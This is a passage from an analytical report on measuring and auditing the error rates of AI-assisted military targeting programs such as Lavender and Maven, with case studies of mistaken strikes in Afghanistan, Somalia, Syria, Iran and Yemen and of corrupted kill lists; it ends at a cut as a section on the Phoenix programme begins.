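If the analysts find 40 errors in 400 files, the program's estimated error rate is 10 percent and its estimated precision is 90 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points. On a list of 37,000 people, the longest reported for Lavender, an error rate in that range would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names.

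A bigger sample narrows the range, but slowly. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

| Files checked | Errors found | Likely error rate | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 to 16% | 1,500 to 5,900 |
| 400 | 40 | 7 to 13% | 2,600 to 4,800 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 8.5 to 11.5% | 3,200 to 4,200 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, the analysts would need to check about 300 files and find no errors. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If they find one error, they need about 475 files to support the same claim. Even an error rate of 1 percent would leave 370 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

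A review of this kind measures false positives much better than missed targets. In the earlier SKYNET example, the program missed 500 of the 1,000 couriers among 55 million phone users. Only about one unmarked phone in 110,000 belonged to a courier, so a random sample of 400 unmarked phones would almost certainly include none of theirs. Analysts can learn more about missed targets by sampling people just below the threshold, which also shows how many mistakes a lower threshold would add.

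### Look for uneven errors and drift

An overall error rate can hide a district where the program works badly. Suppose the 400 files come equally from five districts. If the program is wrong 20 percent of the time in one district and 7.5 percent in the other four, its overall error rate is still 10 percent. With only 80 files from each district, the margin of error for the worst one is almost 9 points, so the reviewers might not be sure that it differs from the others. They can narrow that margin by checking more files from any district where they suspect a problem.

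The same applies to people such as the journalist Ahmad Zaidan, whose ordinary work resembles that of a militant. A random sample of 400 might contain one journalist or none. Reviewers therefore need separate samples of journalists, police officers, aid workers, drivers and traders, and should report the error rate for each group.

Drift is a change in accuracy over time, often because people change their behaviour. In a city under bombardment, families flee from one address to another and share whatever phones still work. A program that treats frequent moves and new phones as suspicious could then give thousands of civilians higher scores, even though its code had not changed.

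Reviewers test for drift by comparing one sample with the next. If they find 40 errors in 400 files in January and 60 in another 400 in April, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but an increase to 52 easily could be. They can also watch for signs of drift without knowing the truth about any suspect, such as a sudden rise in the number of people above the threshold or a change in the average score.

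Reviewers also need a new sample whenever the threshold is lowered. For example, a list of 20,000 people might have an error rate of 10 percent. If an officer then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 25 percent are wrongly listed, the whole list has 6,250 wrong names, or about 17 percent. Without a new sample, the officer can still quote the 10 percent from the last review.

### Trace the sources and check the strikes

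For each name in the sample, reviewers should trace every piece of evidence to its origin, because three reports may all repeat one informant or the program's own score. With good records, the agency can also find every name that depends on an informant who turns out to be a liar. Tracing the evidence may also expose someone inside the system who has tampered with a file.

The next step is to compare the program's predictions with evidence about who the strikes killed. Investigators can look at death notices, seized documents, interviews with relatives, and the membership lists of armed groups. A target's phone going silent after a strike doesn't show that the prediction was right, because the phone would also go silent if its owner was a civilian.

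If the military labels unintended victims as enemies killed in action, as the leaked American slides described, its strike reports can make a program look better than it is. The 2022 White House rules required agencies to report the identities of the dead, which reviewers could have checked, but those rules are no longer in force.

### Give the result to someone who can stop the program

The review should go to an official who can suspend the program without the consent of the command that uses it. The annual review of listed people under the 2013 American rules had no such official, because the head of the nominating agency had the final say on removing a name. The reviewing official should set a limit on the error rate in advance. One possible rule is to suspend the program if the error rate could plausibly be above 5 percent. A program with 40 errors in 400 files would fail by a wide margin.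 One with 16 errors would also fail, because the likely range for a 4 percent error rate extends to about 6 percent.

A reasonable objection to automatic suspension is that analysts would have to find targets without the program and might make more mistakes than it does. The review can test this by including names chosen by analysts alone in the same blind sample. If the analysts' error rate is 15 percent and the program's is 10, suspending only the program would raise the error rate, and the military has to fix both or strike fewer people.

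An agency that suspends the program must also withdraw the names the program added while it was unreliable, until analysts have checked each one. Otherwise, if the program has been unreliable since March and is stopped in June, the people it marked in April and May stay on the list.

### How often should it happen?

The interval between reviews should depend on how fast the list grows. If a program adds 100 names a day and 10 percent are wrong, a 90-day interval lets through 900 wrong names, and a yearly interval lets through 3,650. If the program keeps running during a four-week review, it adds another 280. These figures count names rather than deaths, and later checks may catch some of the errors.

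Reviews on a fixed schedule seem even less adequate for larger operations. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said his command had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Many of these would be buildings or launchers, but at 1,000 targets a day, a 10 percent error rate would produce 900 wrong targets in nine days.

Small daily checks can find a serious problem much sooner. Suppose analysts check five of each day's 100 names, or 35 a week, and call a full review whenever they find three errors in a week. If the program's error rate is 1 percent, chance alone would trigger a review in about one week in 200. If the rate jumps to 10 percent, there is about a 70 percent chance of a review being triggered within the first week, by the end of which the program would have added about 70 wrong names. At eight hours per file, the checks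 would keep five analysts busy each day.

Some events should trigger a full review ahead of schedule, even if the daily checks show no problem. The directive requires a new approval for an autonomous weapon when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's countermeasures change, and that list is a good start. A program that scores people should also get a full review when its threshold changes, when a source of data is added or discredited, or when large numbers of people move. A strike that kills the wrong person should trigger one too, as should a sharp fall in the number of names that approvers reject, because they may have stopped examining them.

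### When nobody knows the truth

The hardest problem is that analysts often can't establish whether a suspect really was a militant. A hospital can test a program that reads scans by comparing its results with later biopsies, but intelligence agencies rarely get such definite evidence, and the suspects may be dead and unable to explain themselves.

Suppose the analysts in the sample of 400 find 300 real targets, 40 errors and 60 people they can't classify. The error rate could then be anywhere from 10 percent, if all 60 are militants, to 25 percent, if none are. On a list of 37,000, that is 3,700 to 9,250 wrong names, much wider than the range from sampling error. Checking more files would not narrow the range, because the share of unclear cases would probably stay the same.

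How a review counts those 60 people is partly a legal choice. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which is a good reason to count the 60 as errors when deciding whether the names belong on a kill list. A programmer trying to improve the software might leave them out, since their cases give little evidence of what the program got wrong. The review should give readers both figures, with and without the 60, and label them clearly.

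The analysts make mistakes too. If the information that caused the program's error also misleads them, they will confirm the error. If 10 percent of the names are wrong and the analysts notice only half of them, they will report an error rate of 5 percent, and a larger sample will only make them more confident in that figure. They can also wrongly reject a real militant whose file contains little evidence.

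Identifying the dead provides even weaker evidence of who was a militant. Suppose investigators examine 200 strikes, each on one listed person, and identify the person killed in 60 of them. They find that 12 of the 60, or 20 percent, were not militants. Across all 200 strikes, the number could be anywhere from 12 to 152. The 60 are unlikely to be typical, because an armed group may publicly honour its dead, which makes militants easier to identify, and a well-known civilian's family may attract journalists.

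Reviewers can get firmer evidence by testing the program on people whose status is already clear. They could run it on records of 5,000 local hospital and aid workers whom they have good reason to consider civilians. If it marks 25 of them, its false-alarm rate in that group is 0.5 percent, which would produce 5,000 false names in a population of a million civilians. Hospital staff may travel and use their phones differently from farmers, so the test can't establish the rate for all civilians, but it doesn't depend on analysts guessing who was a militant.

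### What audits of the terrorist watchlist found

The nearest American precedent is the terrorist watchlist, the government's central list of known or suspected terrorists. Officials use it to screen travellers, visa applicants and people stopped by the police. Agencies nominate people for it, as they do for a kill list, and most of those listed never see the evidence. The consequences are much less severe than those of being on a kill list, but outsiders have been able to examine the watchlist process.

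The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence, audited the watchlist in 2007. The auditors tested records that the list's own quality staff had already checked and still found many with errors or inconsistencies. A second audit, in 2009, examined how the FBI nominated people and found that the bureau had failed to list some people it was investigating for terrorism. The bureau had also often been slow to remove people after closing their cases.

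These audits show that a review can find mistakes that internal checks have missed. They also show the limits of checking paperwork. The auditors could compare an entry with the case file behind it, but they could not establish from this whether the person was a terrorist, because the file itself could be wrong.

The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, shows how long a simple mistake can last. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a nomination form for her the wrong way round, ticking the boxes he should have left blank, and unintentionally put her on the no-fly list. In January 2005 the police arrested her at San Francisco airport.

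The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath in Ibrahim's lawsuit. A federal judge ruled in her favour the following year and ordered the government to correct its records. Ibrahim could sue because she was alive and knew that something had happened to her. An analyst who compared the form with the agent's notes might have caught the error in an afternoon. Someone who checked only that the form was complete would have missed it, as would a program that treated the list as reliable training data.

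### Who would carry out the reviews?

The Pentagon has been cutting the jobs that such reviews would need, or leaving them unfilled. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for collecting data after they enter service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Removing duplicate tests could save money without harm, but continuous monitoring takes more staff than a single test before a weapon enters service.

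The offices that study civilian deaths could supply the evidence from past strikes. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and learn from earlier mistakes. In early 2025 it moved to close the center and a related policy office, as Hegseth was making "lethality" the department's priority. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 still has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson described to Bloomberg as one of its key updates. Commanders may therefore have more written guidance on civilian harm but fewer specialists to investigate what went wrong.

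The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is the office closest to the software. It could employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, such as generative AI guidance. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished.

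Hegseth defended the general approach in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as AI that works in operations, since good testing shows users what a system can and can't do. The dispute is partly about speed, and the daily checks described above would delay a strike only if they found a problem.

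GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it must meet. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Even if it does both, nobody will be required to measure how often a targeting program is wrong.

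## Have strikes approved by people hit the right people?

Often they have not. In the best-documented American campaign, almost nine in ten of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended target, although some may have been fighters. Stricter rules seem to save civilian lives. There is too little evidence to say whether AI has made strikes more or less accurate, partly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

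### Operation Haymaker

Operation Haymaker was an American special forces campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Kunar and Nuristan, two provinces in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* draws on leaked military slides that cover January 2012 to February 2013. The force was unusually well placed to find people because it had informants on the ground and support from the CIA and the NSA. According to the source who leaked the slides, every mission began as a hunt for one person. If the force killed or captured him, it recorded a "jackpot".

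Over five months in the middle of 2012, the force carried out as many raids as airstrikes:

| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |

The raids also captured 61 people. The success rate is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so it leaves out everyone else who died. The slide doesn't show whether the 155 dead include the 19 targets. The airstrikes killed 136 other people if they do and 155 if they don't, so either way almost nine in ten of the dead were not the target.

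Some of the nine in ten who were not the intended targets were probably enemies, but the military labelled all of them "enemies killed in action" by default. The source thought most of the others were men or teenage boys in groups, who died because intelligence suggested that the target might be among them.

Part of the explanation is that the approvers read a file on one man and agreed that the force could kill him, but nobody had a file on the men standing next to him. Those men's main protection was an estimate of collateral damage, which does little for a bystander if analysts assume he is a fighter.

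The force's 27 airstrikes produced 19 jackpots, so at least eight strikes did not kill their target. In late October 2012 officers requested approval to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Within a week, analysts had matched a man on a drone's camera to intercepted signals linked to Munib, and the crew killed him. The military recorded him as an enemy killed in action, with confirmation of his identity still pending. Several days later, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had just killed Munib in a security operation. Either NATO gave a misleading account of the drone strike or the missile had killed someone else.

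Airstrikes killed more people per jackpot when the campaign was busiest. Over the full 14 months, they killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots. The busiest five months accounted for 155 of those deaths and about 19 of the jackpots, or about eight deaths per jackpot. The other nine months had 64 deaths and about 16 jackpots, or about four deaths per jackpot. These numbers are too small to prove that the faster pace caused more mistakes, but they are a reason to worry that it did.

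### How the Kabul team misread an aid worker

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine of his relatives. Seven of the ten were children, and the youngest was two. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians, lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Roque explains in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that a military strike team in Qatar was trying to stop the next attack.

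The team had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Ahmadi drove one, and that morning he stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State. The team watched him for about eight hours and treated everything he did as evidence against him. His laptop bag reminded them of the bag used in the airport bombing, and the containers of water that he and his colleagues loaded into the car looked like explosives to them. When he drove into the courtyard of his home, his family came out to meet him. The team missed evidence of a child that was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

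The second blast after the missile hit probably came from a gas tank, but officials took it as proof that the car had been carrying explosives. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had visited the house, spoken to relatives and colleagues, and obtained security camera footage from Ahmadi's office.

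The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led the official review of the Kabul strike. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. The public received a one-page summary because the full report is classified.

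Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which the team had carried out quickly and under serious threat. He noted that he had weeks to study the same data the team had to assess in hours. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues, however, that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme.

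Both have a point. Ahmadi was not on a kill list, so no interagency group had examined a file on him, and the team treated the strike as self-defence. It was effectively a signature strike, since the team did not know who he was and judged him by his behaviour. But people also interpret ordinary behaviour as hostile outside emergencies, and Haymaker's officers, who had far more time, also missed many of their targets. In Kabul, having many people involved didn't help much because they all started from the same suspicion.

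### What the Pentagon's own files showed

Few strikes receive as much scrutiny as the one in Kabul. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, dating from September 2014 to January 2018. She visited dozens of the strike sites and published her findings in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021).

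The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible, about one in six. Its investigators had visited a strike site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They often relied on video from the aircraft, which could be short and could not show who was inside a building. None of the files Khan received contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

The military's files listed misidentification as the cause of only 4 percent of the cases it had accepted. At the places Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. In one case in Ramadi, Iraq, the crew's camera showed a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building that the military believed was a fighting position. The military struck the building, and a later review concluded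 that the object had been a child.

Khan's sites were not a random sample, so her 17 percent figure may not apply to the whole air war. Many of these strikes were also urgent attacks in support of troops, which received far less review than a nomination to a kill list. But approvers can only learn from mistakes that someone finds. If investigators don't visit the site and rely on the same video that misled the crew, they are likely to repeat the crew's mistake, and the next approver will hear that the method works.

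### Do stricter rules help?

The best evidence that rules matter comes from Pakistan. In a speech in May 2013, President Obama announced the standard of near-certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Bennett-Jones, a journalist writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, compared the Bureau's figures from before and after the speech. The 371 earlier strikes had killed between 416 and 953 civilians, while the next 42 killed between zero and six. Even using the lowest estimate for the earlier strikes and the highest for the later ones, civilian deaths fell from more than one per strike to one for every seven strikes.

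But the earlier period goes back to 2004, so the comparison can't show when deaths fell or why. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) used regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump when a rule changes. Better cameras and more experienced analysts should reduce deaths gradually, so a sharp drop at the cutoff is more likely to come from the rule. The paper estimated that the standard prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two casualties per strike, and about 320 civilian casualties altogether.

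The weak point in the researchers' argument is the date the standard took effect. Obama announced it in 2013, but Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes*, an article by the same researchers, says he had adopted it by 2011. If something else changed abruptly that year, their method would attribute the result to the standard. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, says the United States was also buying better drones, hiring more analysts and linguists, and training more operators in this period. Most of those changes were gradual, which favours the researchers' explanation. But the article also recalls a 2011 strike on a tribal meeting in Datta Khel that killed dozens of people, and the outcry over it could have made operators more careful at once, regardless of the written rule.

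The Bureau counted deaths mainly from press reports, so American officials could not lower its totals by classifying more of the dead as fighters. But the researchers' published graph uses the midpoint between the Bureau's lowest and highest counts, which for the strikes before the speech is about 685 deaths, well above the minimum of 416. Either figure would show a fall, but the size of the fall depends on which one is used.

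In January 2015 a CIA strike near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, who the agency had not known were there. Raman and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that under the policy American strikes killed only their intended targets.

Lushenko, in *How to avoid civilian casualties during drone strikes*, also argues that protecting civilians in this way does not reduce security. This is harder to establish from counts of the dead, because they leave out militants who escaped when an officer held his fire. In its own study of Yemen and Somalia, the Pentagon complained that the standard left fewer chances to strike, which is at least some drawback.

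Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, question the common assumption that drones are inherently precise. Officials had called drone strikes "surgical", but nearly every outside estimate of civilian deaths in Pakistan differed sharply from the government's. Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the military, told The Intercept that drone strikes there were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by crewed aircraft. He blamed the narrow view from a drone's camera and the difficulty of coordinating teams spread around the world. Most of his data are secret, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions. Still, his finding fits the evidence from Pakistan that similar drones can kill many civilians or few, depending on how people use them.

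### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia offers a rare chance to compare strikes before and after the military introduced AI. The military deployed Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. His study for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the counts:

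| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as in the first period, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which could be due to chance. The proportions in the last row amount to roughly nine strikes that harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, and a difference of this size is not unusual with such small numbers.

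The larger difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the near-certainty requirement there. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this, according to The Intercept (2020). The administration also let officials further down the chain of command approve strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command (AFRICOM), said the looser rules let his forces attack targets more quickly.

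The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes one participant as saying there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He said a team in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before it fired, such as the absence of civilians. The conditions were looser in Africa, he said, and he never worked out what was required in Somalia.

The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and the loose rules. A better test would compare only the strikes after March 2017, with and without Maven. The published totals do not allow this comparison, but some individual cases help. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) investigated five strikes in which it said 14 civilians had died. At least two of the strikes, in October and November 2017, came after the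 rules changed but before Maven was in use.

It is also unclear how often the troops used the software, which they disconnected at first. If they left it off for months, many of the 153 strikes did not involve AI.

Shabibi acknowledges these problems and claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that claim, but they don't rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have cancelled out an improvement in accuracy. They also point to a risk from striking more often. Maven is meant to find more targets in less time, and a military that strikes twice as often with the same error rate will kill about twice as many people by mistake.

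### The van at Barisha

The clearest account of Maven's role in a particular strike comes from Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

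Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both of Barakat's friends and blowing off his right arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

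On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then judged that the people inside were a threat. The detection still mattered, because without it the men might have driven home unnoticed. It would count as a success in a measure of how accurately Maven detects vehicles, but evaluating the whole strike would require knowing how the commander decided that the vehicle was hostile. The unreleased review might include that information.

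### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

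Sources who knew the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry told CNN that US Central Command had based the target's coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The school had a website and was active on social media. Even without secret intelligence, someone who looked up the address or compared two satellite images taken ten years apart could have noticed that part of the base had changed use.

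It is not clear how many people had the chance to look at the target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, or about 42 an hour. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it. According to Democracy Now!, they had received no official explanation by late March, and the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a role.

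Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had maintained the data that went into Maven. They are probably right about where the error began, but they leave out the effect of speed. When software can prepare hundreds of coordinates in a day, it is harder to check each one by hand. Neither Minab nor Barisha proves that software caused the deaths. In both cases, people had the authority to stop the attack but apparently lacked, or did not look for, the information that would have made them stop it.

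In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian casualty team, which investigates such mistakes, from ten people to one, according to Politico reporting cited by Military Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened after a strike causes grave civilian harm. A pause in the middle of a war could lead to deaths if the targets are missile launchers, but the military could check the age of the intelligence behind its remaining targets while still attacking those it had already verified.

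### Why the counts differ

American officials and outside groups disagree about how many civilians these strikes kill. In 2019 AFRICOM claimed it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*). Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) it was not plausible that all of the roughly 800 people AFRICOM said it had killed were enemy fighters. By mid-2026 AFRICOM had confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated up to 170, according to Guardian figures reported by Al Jazeera.

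Much of the gap comes from how each side counts doubtful cases. Lewis and Vavrichek note that under international humanitarian law, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In Haymaker, the military did not count such people as civilians. If 136 people besides the targets died in those 27 airstrikes and nobody knows who any of them were, the civilian death toll is zero by the military's method and 136 by the legal one.

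The two sides also require different amounts of evidence. In November 2025, AFRICOM carried out strikes around the Somali town of Jamaame, where residents said about a dozen civilians had died. In 2026, AFRICOM concluded that the available information did not show its strikes had more likely than not caused the deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A UN-led monitoring network had recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area but could not tell which forces were responsible, because there was also fighting on the ground. An official count that includes only proven cases therefore tends to be too low, while an outside maximum may include people killed by someone else.

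Whoever is right, the Haymaker figures and the Kabul strike show that human approval can fail badly. The Haymaker figures are the military's own, and the Pentagon admits that everyone it killed in the Kabul strike was a civilian. Neither case gives a general error rate for human approval, because Haymaker's slides don't identify most of the dead and Kabul was a single strike.

The counts also leave out the strikes that approvers refused. If an officer rejects ten bad proposals and approves an eleventh, the public sees only the strike that killed the wrong person. Measuring how much approval helps would require a record of refusals and of what was later learned about the people spared. No such record is public, so the most useful evidence comes from places where the rules changed and someone kept counting the same way, as the Bureau did in Pakistan.

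Checking whom strikes have hit is becoming harder in Somalia. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and told reporters the pause was temporary. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), it carried out at least 104 strikes in the first 11 months of 2026 and had still not resumed publishing the estimates by December.

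## How have kill lists been corrupted?

The best-proven cases of corruption in state killing involved soldiers and a private company, not drone strikes. In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians and collected rewards meant for killing guerrillas. In Aden, Yemen, a company working for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) tried to assassinate a member of parliament, and the company's founder later admitted running the assassination programme. The best-known suspicion of corruption behind an American air strike, in Yemen in 2010, remains unproved.

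To prove corruption, an investigator has to show that someone used the targeting process for gain. The death of an innocent person is not enough, because honest mistakes also kill innocent people.

| Case | How the victims died | Who chose or reported the target | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marib, Yemen, 2010 | Missile, reportedly from a crewed jet | Yemeni intelligence | Deliberate deception suspected, not proved |
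| Takhar, Afghanistan, 2010 | Air strike, reportedly by jets and helicopters | American analysts, using phone data | Identity disputed, no sign of corruption |
| Phoenix, Vietnam, to the early 1970s | Raids and fighting on the ground | Mostly local militias | Abuses reported, scale only estimated |
| Colombia, mainly 2002–2008 | Soldiers on the ground | Soldiers and recruiters | Proved by a tribunal |
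| Aden, Yemen, from 2015 | Bombs and guns, with a drone filming one attack | The UAE, according to a contractor | First attack admitted, later ones disputed |
| Boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, from 2025 | Drones and other aircraft | The US government | Strikes admitted, legality disputed |

### A partner's intelligence in Yemen

On the evening of 24 May 2010, an American missile killed Jaber al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Marib province. He had gone into the desert to persuade members of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch to surrender. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports three to six civilians and one or two militants killed. Local people blamed a drone that had been flying over the area for months, but later accounts describe an attack by a Harrier, a crewed jet, after weeks of drone surveillance.

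Shabwani was probably never on a kill list. Yemeni intelligence had told the Americans about a gathering of al-Qaeda leaders, and the Americans attacked it. If someone in the Yemeni government wanted him dead, that person would have needed only to report the meeting, make sure he attended and leave out his name, without nominating him or forging a file.

Some American officials came to believe this had happened. The Wall Street Journal reported their suspicions in December 2011, and Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike* quotes one of them as saying, "We think we got played." According to a passage of the Journal's article reproduced by the blog emptywheel, several current and former military officials said the Yemenis had supplied intelligence for the strike without mentioning that Shabwani would be there. One official reportedly found the omission suspicious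 because the report was otherwise so detailed.

Shabwani's father said the government knew where his son was "because they sent him there", according to Newser's *US Thinks Saleh Tricked It Into Killing Rival*. A Yemeni intelligence officer was also reportedly at the meeting. If he was, his agency could have known who else attended.

Shabwani's disputes also provided a possible motive for misleading the Americans. He had clashed with relatives of President Ali Abdullah Saleh over money for services in Marib. Abdul Ghani al-Iryani, a Yemeni political analyst, said Shabwani also had a commercial dispute with the head of one of the country's intelligence agencies. An official with a private quarrel could have misled the Americans without Saleh's knowledge.

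A plot remains unproven. Yemeni officials denied knowing that Shabwani was at the site, and other American officials doubted that anyone had deliberately misled them. Shabwani's death also badly hurt Saleh's government. Long War Journal's *Yemeni airstrike kills deputy governor, al Qaeda operatives* (2010) reported that his tribe attacked a military camp, power lines and an oil pipeline. By one estimate, the pipeline's closure had cost Yemen more than $1 billion by June 2011. This damage makes the theory that his killing was carefully planned less convincing, although a plotter might have failed to foresee it.

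Poor American intelligence could also explain the strike. The Joint Special Operations Command, which carried it out, had few informants of its own in Yemen. An official involved told the Journal that the Americans did not really know who attended such meetings and that the command "wasn't as up to speed as they should have been".

Military officials, the US ambassador and President Obama were among those who approved the strike, but their approval was a weak check because they all relied on the same Yemeni report. A second source could have helped whether the Yemenis were lying or had merely left something out. For example, an informant in Shabwani's tribe might have known that he was mediating.

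The Americans reportedly learned of his death only when his tribe began its attacks. The Yemeni government apologised and promised an inquiry but never published findings. The US military could not send investigators. Strikes in Yemen stopped for about a year. According to Newser, the United States also tightened its restrictions on targets and moved its Predator drones to a base closer to Yemen.

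### A disputed phone identification in Afghanistan

A few months later, a strike in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan also killed a man whom local people knew as a civilian, but nobody appears to have planned it for personal gain. On 2 September 2010, American forces bombed a convoy of election campaigners, killing ten people, including Zabet Amanullah. According to Clark's *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, he was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

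The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official in Takhar, and that "Zabet Amanullah" was his alias. Analysts had tracked phones they linked to Amin. Clark's interviews indicated that Amin and Amanullah were two different men, and that Amanullah had been living openly in Kabul. Michael Semple, a researcher on the Taliban, later found and interviewed a living Muhammad Amin in Pakistan. The military stood by its identification.

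If Clark is right, the analysts probably linked two men through their phone calls and mistook them for one person. They could have checked this by asking people in Kabul or Takhar about Amanullah, who was well known and campaigning in public. Clark blames intelligence failings, and no known informant profited from the mistake.

In Marib, by contrast, the information came from a government that may have had a reason to want the victim dead. To tell an honest mistake from a corrupt killing, investigators need to know who supplied the information, what that person knew and whether they benefited from the death.

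### Feuds and debts in the Phoenix programme

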